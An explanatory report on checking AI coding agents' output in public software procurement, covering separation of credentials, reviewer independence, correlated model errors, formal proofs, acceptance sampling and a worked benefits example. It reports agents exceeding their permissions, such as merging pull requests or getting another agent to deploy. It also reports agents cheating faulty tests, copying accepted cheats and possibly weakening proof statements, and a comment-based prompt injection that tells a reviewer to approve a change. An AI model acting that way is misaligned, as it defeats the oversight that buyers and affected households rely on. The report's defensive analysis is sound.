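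Manji's other main recommendation is to keep agents' credentials away from the controls that govern them. His account could both approve changes and alter the gate's settings, and every settings change he found in the transcripts came from an agent session. Written instructions were a poor substitute for limits on access. In August, an agent that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text.

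Clinton describes much the same lesson in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. One of Anthropic's agents could investigate faults but not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could write code, asking it to push the fix. A human review stopped this. Separate accounts are therefore not enough if one agent can get another to do what it is not allowed to do itself. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests that firms ask whether they test separation of duties along the whole transaction chain or only within each account.

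For Bashi AI, at least, following the recommendations would not have taken much time. Manji could have given the 71 approvals himself, at about five a day, though reading each change properly would have taken longer. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using his account. He planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals they had submitted in his name.

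## Independent verification when the verifier is also a model

If Bashi AI gives its review agent a separate account, the company's records will accurately show that an agent approved a change, but not whether that approval is good evidence that the change works. When one session of Claude writes code and another approves it, the second may miss a mistake for the same reason the first made it.

IEEE 1012 defines a checker's independence from the developer in technical, managerial and financial terms. These criteria still make sense when both are models, though they seem to give rather different results.

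### Training, instructions and money

Technical independence is hard to get from a second copy of the same model. A fresh session has no memory of writing the code, but it has the same training. If the model misread a clause about overtime once, it could easily misread it again. A model from another company is usually a better choice, although models from different companies also share errors.

A reviewer that starts from the coding agent's summary may adopt the agent's misunderstanding. *Adversarial Review* (2026) includes the instructions for a protocol called MARS, in which three reviewer agents work in parallel without seeing one another's output. Each is supposed to work out what a correct fix would do before it reads the change. But the change is in the same message as the instructions, so the reviewer has it from the start. It would be safer to send the problem first, store the reviewer's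 answer and only then send the code. For the city's payroll, the reviewer would also need the union agreement.

Managerial independence depends on who writes the checker's instructions, decides what it examines and receives its findings. A model has no career to protect, but one sentence in its instructions can make it more lenient. The executives in charge of Phoenix influenced their review by approving the reviewers' questions and interviewees. The manager of a coding team can influence a model's review more easily, by editing the text file that contains its instructions.

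The manager can also run the review again, since a model's answers vary. Suppose a reviewer catches a particular defect in 90 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, a team that runs the reviewer five times and keeps the most favourable result has a 41 per cent chance of getting an approval (1 − 0.9⁵). Somebody outside the development team should therefore control the reviewer and keep the result of every run.

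Financial independence requires someone other than the coding agent's vendor to pay for the check. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its Copilot reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent, and began billing these reviews to the customer's organisation. The customer pays, but the money goes to the company that sells the agent and has an interest in its work passing.

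Days later, GitHub added the option to count Copilot's approvals. Administrators can restrict the option to certain files, and a later commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it would cancel a person's. A city that wanted a financially independent check would have to buy the reviewer from another vendor, although none of this shows that Copilot favours GitHub's own agent.

### When both checkers miss the same defect

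A second checker helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share p of all defects. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p². If the misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The second term follows from the definition of correlation. If each checker's result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the variance of that result is p(1 − p), and the probability that both checkers miss exceeds p² by r times that variance.

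| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If each checker misses 10 per cent of defects and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the second catches less than half of what the first missed. A second checker that missed half of all defects would do slightly better if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, because the two together would miss only 5 per cent.

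Engineers once proposed writing a critical program several times, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote, because they hoped that people who worked separately would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

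Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. In fact this happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

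Some of the shared faults came from gaps in understanding. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The researchers did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. A common education does not explain the pattern either, because the shared faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

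The published counts also show that a second program was still worth having. An average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That was still roughly 36 times as many joint failures as independence would predict. The correlation r in the formula was only about 0.02, but when checkers seldom fail, even a tiny correlation can account for most of their joint failures.

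Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and their students wrote code rather than checking it. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program.

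### Models that share mistakes

Language models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture.

Better models may make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common. Suppose, as an invented example, that two checkers' miss rates each fall from 10 to 5 per cent while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of defects that both miss then rises slightly, from 2.8 to 3.1 per cent. A buyer therefore can't judge a pair of checkers from their separate scores.

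Shared errors can also make a model favour its own output, or that of a closely related model, even if it has no preference for the author. It approves a mistake because it would have made the same mistake.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer and corrected for chance, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means the most possible. They also tried to predict which pairs would share errors.

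How similar two models' answers were in meaning did not help predict how often the models shared errors. The shared-error score was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were most alike in meaning and 0.139 for those whose answers were least alike. Similarity measured by file compression was a better predictor. This measure relies on the fact that a compression program can store two texts with common patterns in less space together than separately. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth, though even those pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. A buyer should therefore not assume that two reviewers are independent because their comments read differently.

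These scores count only identical wrong answers to questions with fixed answers, so they do not measure the r in the formula. A buyer can estimate r by giving both checkers the same code with known defects and counting how many each misses and how many both miss.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

Many published figures show how many of a reviewer's reports are correct, which is easier to measure than how many defects it misses. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible security holes in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had examined 1,900 of them, and 1,726 (90.8 per cent) were real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

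That is a low rate of false alarms, but p can't be calculated from it. If a program has 100 defects and a reviewer reports ten, nine of them real, 90 per cent of its reports are correct but it has missed 91 defects. The 1,900 may also be unrepresentative, since Anthropic (2026) gives priority to the most severe findings. Defects also still have to be repaired after they are found. By 2 November the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629.

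Security holes are also easier to confirm than many other faults, because they often make a program crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers a harder kind of fault, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest worked best. The gardener's missing overtime would be at least as hard to find, because the program runs normally.

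Researchers need known faults to measure how many a model judge misses. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of program specifications written by language models, in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures. In an experiment from November 2026, judges did far better at spotting deliberate cheating.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code that merely fitted the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the problem, or cheat, for example by returning the wrong answer that the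 test expected.

Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could look up the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read and labeled the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents that wrote the code. Correlated error is probably less of a problem when a model breaks a rule it understands than when it misunderstands the task. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always with a "rejected" label, also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test.

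Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82 per cent cheated if it was labelled as accepted.

Most of the results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But models may behave differently in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave every agent a faulty test. Real projects presumably have fewer faulty tests, but OpenAI's audits suggest they are not rare.

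These agents were writing code, so applying the results to checkers takes an extra inference. Still, a checker that reads a history of accepted shortcuts gets the same signal about what the project tolerates. It should record its own verdict before it sees anyone else's. Hiding the verdicts is only a partial remedy, because a checker has to read the existing code to see whether a change fits. In one of Vaid's experiments, removing the labels only reduced the number of agents that copied the cheat from 81 to 74 out of 84. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would at least make it harder for a cheat to be labelled as accepted.

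### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace people as reviewers of routine changes. His best evidence concerns the weakness of human review. He cites a Microsoft study which concluded that reviews there did not find deep logical bugs, and figures showing that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours reviewing code. If agents write code faster than people can read it, reviewers either delay the work or approve it without much thought. The rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

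His evidence that agents can do better is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, where the best agents went from solving under 2 per cent of problems to over 70 per cent in about two years. But SWE-bench tests whether agents can write patches, not review them, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. The studies of AI review he relies on most are from 2022 and 2023. They may well understate what current models can do, but they don't show that a model can replace a reviewer today.

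Monperrus accepts that a model may fail to notice the kinds of security flaws that models in its own family tend to write. He recommends specialised models for security, and he would require several independent agents to agree in order to catch missed defects in general. How much that helps depends on r, which his paper does not estimate. He also acknowledges that somebody can hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing model to approve the change, a danger that human reviewers don't face. Nobody has a complete defence against this, and several models might follow the same comment.

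He would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must answer, and changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". The last exception is broad. It covers the city's overtime rule, and it would have covered much of Queensland's payroll, since IBM never received a complete account of the pay rules. A team often learns that a requirement was missing only after the software has failed.

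Monperrus is probably right that a good model that reads a whole change is a better check than a person who approves it in four minutes. His argument is much weaker when applied to people who try the program on real work, as Queensland's acceptance testers did, because they can find errors in the requirements as well as in the code.

### Proofs that a program can check

Formal verification can avoid correlated error because the final check doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. A model can write the proof, and a proof checker, a small conventional program, then tests whether each step follows. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

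Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test leaves most possible inputs untried, however long it runs.

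OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Anthropic project that automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that the compiled programs would not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. Nobody could read proofs of this length, but a proof checker can check them instead. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

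This guarantee is much stronger evidence than a pass rate, because the agents cannot have practised on the cases that matter and failed on the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers only 239 of these test programs, running in a simplified model of Linux on one type of processor, RISC-V. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a program can avoid all of these and still give the wrong answer.

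Claude could in principle also prove that the city's payroll program follows its specification, but the gardener would still be underpaid because the specification itself is wrong. The project included a proof of this stronger kind, which showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Most of the validation had already happened because programmers have relied on that standard for decades, but a city's pay rules have no such history.

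A formal statement can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells formal verification, give an example in which a model was asked to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a theorem that a payroll program pays the right overtime to everyone who works more than 200 hours in a week would be true of any program, because a week has only 168 hours.

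Such errors seem to be common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Models can also misdescribe the program that the proof is about. In another study, their descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided that problem by proving properties of the compiled programs themselves.

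An agent that cannot complete a proof may find it easier to weaken the statement it has to prove than to fix the program. The buyer should therefore settle the statement before the agent starts, and treat any later edit as a change to the acceptance criteria. Before settling it, the buyer should have someone who knows the union agreement work through a few cases by hand, including the gardener's.

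## Inspecting more work than people can read

A buyer can learn what the software should do by working through a few cases by hand, but still has to check whether the delivered code does it. A fleet of agents can deliver far more code than the buyer's staff could read. Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and, as of September, more than 30,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026).

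The September figure seems to be a peak. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) reports that the company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day early that month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Still, reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, a full working day for 625 people.

Agents do much of the reading that people can't. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that a team of agents reviews nearly every pull request at the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code on the team that builds Claude Code, and that nobody keeps a complete mental model of that code. One of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

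### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a less unusual company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. In its own labelling, the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. The paper's main estimate, which allows for company-wide trends, is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent.

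The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent.

By those percentages, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer before the push. By the end, each 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 of those had no human reviewer, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but people couldn't keep up with the growth in volume.

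Engineers at Trellis (2026) interpreted similar figures from their own company more favourably. Their output grew by 55 per cent and review comments by only 19 per cent, and they concluded that the review burden per unit of code had fallen. Comments per unit fell by about 23 per cent, but a count of comments can't show whether the code needed fewer of them or reviewers were looking less closely.

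### What a revert rate can show

At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly as output doubled. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would presumably have reverted more of the agents' changes if agents had begun breaking the product in obvious ways. But developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of writing a repair. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, so the revert rate is 1 per cent. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4 per cent, but developers know the code less well and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes, the rate is still 1 per cent.

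The number of faults can also triple while their share stays the same, if the number of changes triples. Nobody would have reverted the city's overtime rule, since the program ran normally and the gardener's payslip looked like any other. Reverts also miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues themselves warn. Checking a random sample of finished work is more useful for a public body.

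### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long had to accept goods without inspecting every item. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines *n* items chosen at random from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most *c* of them are defective. The buyer chooses *n* and *c* before the inspection.

If a share *p* of a large batch is defective, each item in the sample is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *c* = 0, that is the chance that the batch passes. Allowing one defective item (*c* = 1) adds *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a sample of 50:

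| Defective share of the batch | Chance of passing with *c* = 0 | Chance of passing with *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | 91% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% |

A sample of fifty changes will usually catch a bad batch, but it is too small to distinguish a good batch from a mediocre one. Batch size hardly matters as long as the batch is much larger than the sample, so a buyer learns about as much from fifty changes out of 30,000 as from fifty out of 3,000.

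Showing that a defect rate is low takes a lot of inspection. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a buyer must check about 3,000 items and find no defects, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. The sample size comes from solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, because a batch with a 0.1 per cent defect rate should pass only 5 per cent of the time. (Dividing three by the rate gives roughly the same answer.) At 30,000 changes a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent still means 30 bad changes a day, much as Horizon's small percentages meant many faulty accounts across the network.

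Sampling assumes that reviewers recognise the defects in the work they inspect. If they miss half of them, a batch with 5 per cent defective items appears to have only 2.5 per cent, and its chance of passing rises from 8 to 28 per cent. Tired reviewers who approve code without comment therefore make sampling less reliable, as well as ordinary review.

### Where sampling breaks down

Sampling works poorly for rare, severe defects. Suppose three of the day's 30,000 changes could each stop thousands of people's payments. Reading a random sample of 3,000, a tenth of the batch, would take 500 hours and still leave about a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of missing all three. The batch's average quality may be excellent, but one of those changes could still leave people unable to pay their rent.

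Copies of one model may share errors, which makes yesterday's batch a less reliable guide to today's. A random sample still estimates the defect rate of the batch it came from, even if every defect has the same cause. Suppose agents write perfect code on 99 days in 100, but on the other day misread a common instruction and get a fifth of their changes wrong. There is a 74 per cent chance that the first 30 days will all be clean. A buyer who then stops inspecting has learned almost nothing about the bad day, although inspecting a random sample of 50 changes on that day would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

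A good record is a weak reason to stop sampling a fleet's work, especially after its model or instructions change. When an inspector finds a defect, the team should search the whole batch for the same mistake before treating it as isolated.

An agent might also behave differently when it suspects a test. If the buyer draws the sample after the agents have delivered everything, no agent can know which of its changes someone will read. A separate trial doesn't have this protection. Agents that work carefully on a made-up claimant called "Test Person 1" may take shortcuts on real work. Trial cases should therefore look like ordinary ones, and the buyer should keep sampling after launch.

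Inspecting changes one at a time will not reveal faults that appear only when the changes run together, so the finished program needs an end-to-end test, as Starliner did.

### Sorting changes by possible harm

Buyers can use limited reading time better by sorting changes by how much harm they could do. Say a city's agents submit 1,000 changes a week, ten of which can alter what somebody is paid. A random sample of 50 would contain none of those ten about 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer could instead read all ten and a random 40 of the rest, which is still 50 changes.

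The sorting should depend on what the changed code can reach, such as payment records, eligibility decisions or personal data. The agent's own description is not good enough, because it may leave out side effects, as Qi and colleagues found.

Size is also a poor guide to which changes people should inspect. Anthropic's review agents found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines, according to InfoQ (2026). That is fewer than one issue per 100 lines in the large pull requests and at least one in the small ones, so small changes are no safer line by line. A small change can also do widespread harm, such as underpaying thousands of people because one number is wrong.

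Some changes will end up in the wrong class, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the low-harm class. If they find a change there that touches payments, the team should sort the whole batch again. He et al. recommend that companies in general do something similar, deciding in advance which pull requests can be accepted without human review and monitoring the code that people no longer review.

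### The rest of the regime

Most of the other controls exist somewhere already, though seldom together and seldom for agents' work.

| Control | Where it is in use | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent cannot see or edit | Coding benchmarks | Making them a condition of accepting delivered software |
| Criteria only the buyer may change | In part: code hosts can require a named person's approval for edits to chosen files | Covering every criterion, with the original kept on record |
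| Limits stated as numbers of people harmed | Not in any of the procurements described here | The whole idea |
| Release to a few users first | Common at large software companies | A stopping rule that the launch team cannot alter |
| Hold points before irreversible steps | Common in engineering | Withholding from agents the credentials for the step |
| A right to reopen acceptance | In law, for latent defects and some revoked acceptances | Extending it to code that nobody read |

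Hidden tests lose their value with use. If agents can resubmit after every failure, they learn a little about the tests each time, and the pass rate ends up overstating the software's quality as much as the Claude compiler's did. The buyer should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace test cases that have already been used on the agents. Hidden tests can also be wrong, so when a change that looks good fails, a person should check the test before blaming the agent.

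Agents should be able to report a bad criterion but not edit it. The same should apply to managers responsible for the launch date, as the Queensland payroll project showed.

Limits should be stated as numbers of people because a percentage can sound small even when it represents many people. A programme also needs a separate limit for each kind of harm. Underpaying twelve households by a dollar each is a nuisance, but one household that loses its whole payment may be unable to pay its rent.

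A staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt before somebody notices it. It needs a rule for when to stop, written before launch, and only somebody outside the project should be able to restart the release. Horizon had such a rule, but the two companies changed how they counted errors during the measurements.

A hold point matters most before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending debt notices, deleting old records or switching off the previous system. Bashi AI found that telling an agent to wait is not enough if it has the access to go ahead.

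The right to reopen acceptance needs careful drafting, because the two sides could argue for years about what a reasonable inspection would have found in code that nobody had time to read. The contract could settle this by defining reasonable inspection as the agreed sampling plan. Any defect the plan missed would then count as latent, and the time limit for reopening acceptance could run from its discovery. A supplier would probably charge more for this, which seems fair because it would be taking on a risk that the buyer otherwise bears without knowing its size.

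### A change to a benefits calculator

Suppose the city pays a housing benefit to 40,000 households every fortnight. A household loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar it earns above $50 a week, and a new law raises that allowance to $80. About 12,000 households earn more than the old allowance, and 2,000 of them receive their wages fortnightly.

The old program stored the fortnightly allowance separately, as $100. One of the city's agents replaces both the weekly and fortnightly allowances with $80, when the fortnightly one should now be $160. A household with fortnightly wages of $400 should lose (400 − 160) ÷ 2, or $120. The new program deducts (400 − 80) ÷ 2, or $160, so the household receives $40 too little. The agent's tests pass because they use weekly wages.

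Before the agents start, two caseworkers separately work out 60 cases, some with fortnightly wages, from the text of the law. The agents see 20 of these and the other 40 stay hidden. The head of benefits sets two limits. No more than 12 households may receive a wrong amount in any pay run, and no household may lose its whole payment by mistake.

The agents then submit 200 pull requests. Twelve can alter payments, 38 affect letters or case records, and 150 affect things like screen layouts and internal reports. Two people read each of the twelve. They might well miss the fault, because the instruction seems to mean "replace the old allowance with $80". One person reads each of the 38, and another reads a random 50 of the 150.

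The hidden cases should catch the error. If they don't, staff freeze the code and run the old and new programs on last month's claims without paying anyone. The new law cannot reduce a payment, so a list of households whose payments fall should be empty, but it has nearly 2,000 names. Staff check examples of every unexpected pattern and some results that look right.

The head of benefits then releases the first hold point, and 400 of the 12,000 households move to the new program. Staff check all 400 payments by hand, and the release stops if two or more are wrong. By the formula above, with *n* = 400 and *c* = 1, this rule has a 91 per cent chance of stopping a program that gets 1 per cent of payments wrong, and a 6 per cent chance of stopping one that gets 0.1 per cent wrong. If the allowance error were still in the program, it would underpay about 67 households instead of 2,000. After a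 clean pay run, 4,000 households move over, and then everyone else.

Two hold points remain. A named official must approve any demand for repayment that relies on the new program before the city sends it, and another official must agree before the city deletes the old program.

| Step | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Working out 60 cases, twice | 120 × 10 minutes | 20 |
| Setting criteria and limits | One meeting and a draft | 4 |
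| Reading 12 high-harm changes, twice | 24 × 90 minutes | 36 |
| Reading 38 medium-harm changes | 38 × 30 minutes | 19 |
| Sampling low-harm changes | 50 × 12 minutes | 10 |
| Checking results of the comparison run | 180 × 10 minutes | 30 |
| Checking the first live payments | 400 × 6 minutes | 40 |
| Checking the second group, and complaints | 200 × 6 minutes, plus 10 hours | 30 |
| Three hold points | 3 × 2 hours | 6 |
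| Checking payments over the next year | 120 × 10 minutes | 20 |
| **Total** | | **215** |

The times are guesses, and odd cases could take an hour each, but the proportions are probably more reliable. Reading code takes only 65 of the 215 hours, and most of the other 150 are spent checking whether people get the right amount of money. Having two people read all 200 pull requests at 90 minutes each would take 600 hours and might still miss the wrong allowance.

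If the agents had submitted 2,000 pull requests for the same law, reading them in the same proportions would take 650 hours. The other 150 hours would hardly change, because they depend on the number of releases and the accuracy the city wants. It therefore helps to keep payment rules in a small, separate part of the program, so that few changes can touch them.

Even this much checking does not prove that the program meets its limit of 12 households with wrong payments. If all 600 of the hand-checked payments in the first two groups are right, the city can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.5 per cent are wrong, which could still mean up to 60 households. To show with the same confidence that the program meets the limit, the city would have to check 3,000 payments and find no errors, which would take another 240 hours. The comparison run covers every household, but it finds only errors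 that produce a suspicious pattern. The city could reasonably stop at 600, as long as it keeps checking after launch and has money ready for corrections.

### Remedies when no contractor did the work

If a contractor had used agents to build the calculator, it would be responsible for their code much as it is for its employees' work. When the city's own staff run the agents, the city may have nobody to claim against. The suppliers of the coding agents that Farrag and Saber studied make the user responsible for checking the output. A city with a subscription has bought access to a service, and if the service worked, the vendor has probably met its obligations, even if the resulting code gets people's benefits wrong.

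Government contract clauses don't fill this gap by themselves. The federal inspection clause applies to supplies that a contractor delivers, and an agency that runs agents on its own code receives no such delivery. The agency could negotiate terms that require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, keep records of the agents' sessions for as long as acceptance can be reopened, and help investigate serious faults. The terms could also require the vendor to contribute to repairs when an agent has broken an explicit instruction. Vendors would probably resist that last term, and a single city has little bargaining power, so several public bodies might have to buy together.

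Members of the US Congress want to move some of the liability to AI developers by law. Three House members published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

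That rule might help if an agent working for the city deleted another organisation's records, but it fits the benefits calculator less well. The underpaid households are third parties, but a court would have to decide whether writing a wrong allowance into a program is an "action against" them, and whether that action was unintended given the city's ambiguous instruction. The city would probably have no claim under the rule because it is the customer.

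Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for people other than a developer's customers to sue the developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model bill for strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, and allow claims for six years after the injury is discovered. That time limit suits software faults, which can go unnoticed for years. Another of the institute's model bills would treat developers as the manufacturers of their models unless someone else had substantially altered them.

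For now, a public body that uses agents directly should assume that it will pay for their mistakes. In the example, the city would underpay the 2,000 households by up to $80,000 a fortnight in total, and correcting their records would take 1,000 hours at half an hour each. The city could set aside money for this before launch and name an official who can spend it without first establishing who was at fault. People who depend on the benefit should not have to wait for the city to settle its dispute with a vendor.

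### Does this rebuild slow procurement?

Teams adopt agents largely because they are fast, and hidden tests, signatures and staged releases bring back some of the delay and paperwork that agents were supposed to eliminate. The comparison run might take a week and each of the first two groups needs a full pay period, so the calculator would reach everyone about five weeks after the agents finished. If 12,000 households are each waiting for up to $15 a week, that delays as much as $900,000. Some of those households need the money now, even though the city can pay it later.

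Part of that delay is avoidable. Caseworkers can prepare the cases while the agents write the code, and if the law is passed months before it takes effect, the comparison run can happen before any payments are due. The two live stages are harder to shorten, because a wrong payment may not be noticed until somebody receives it.

The objection is much stronger for software that does little harm when it fails. The firm that He and colleagues studied moved most of its review to machines without a visible jump in reverts. For a company that can undo a bad change within minutes, and whose customers can leave, the full set of controls would mostly be a waste of time. Even in the city's example, nobody reads 100 of the 200 pull requests before they go through. Benefit claimants need more protection because they cannot take their claim to another city.

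Procurement can produce many documents without being careful. Queensland's payroll project produced test plans, briefings and a risk assessment, but still launched without a full parallel run. The calculator needs a page of criteria, a list of limits, the test results and a few signatures. At 215 hours each, twenty such changes a year would take about 4,300 hours, or the work of two or three full-time staff.

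Some changes can't wait five weeks. If attackers are already using a security hole, the city should release the repair first and inspect it afterwards. It could require a named official to approve each emergency release, finish the skipped checks within a few days and publish how often it has used the exception. If emergency releases become more common as deadlines approach, managers are probably using the exception for changes that are merely late.
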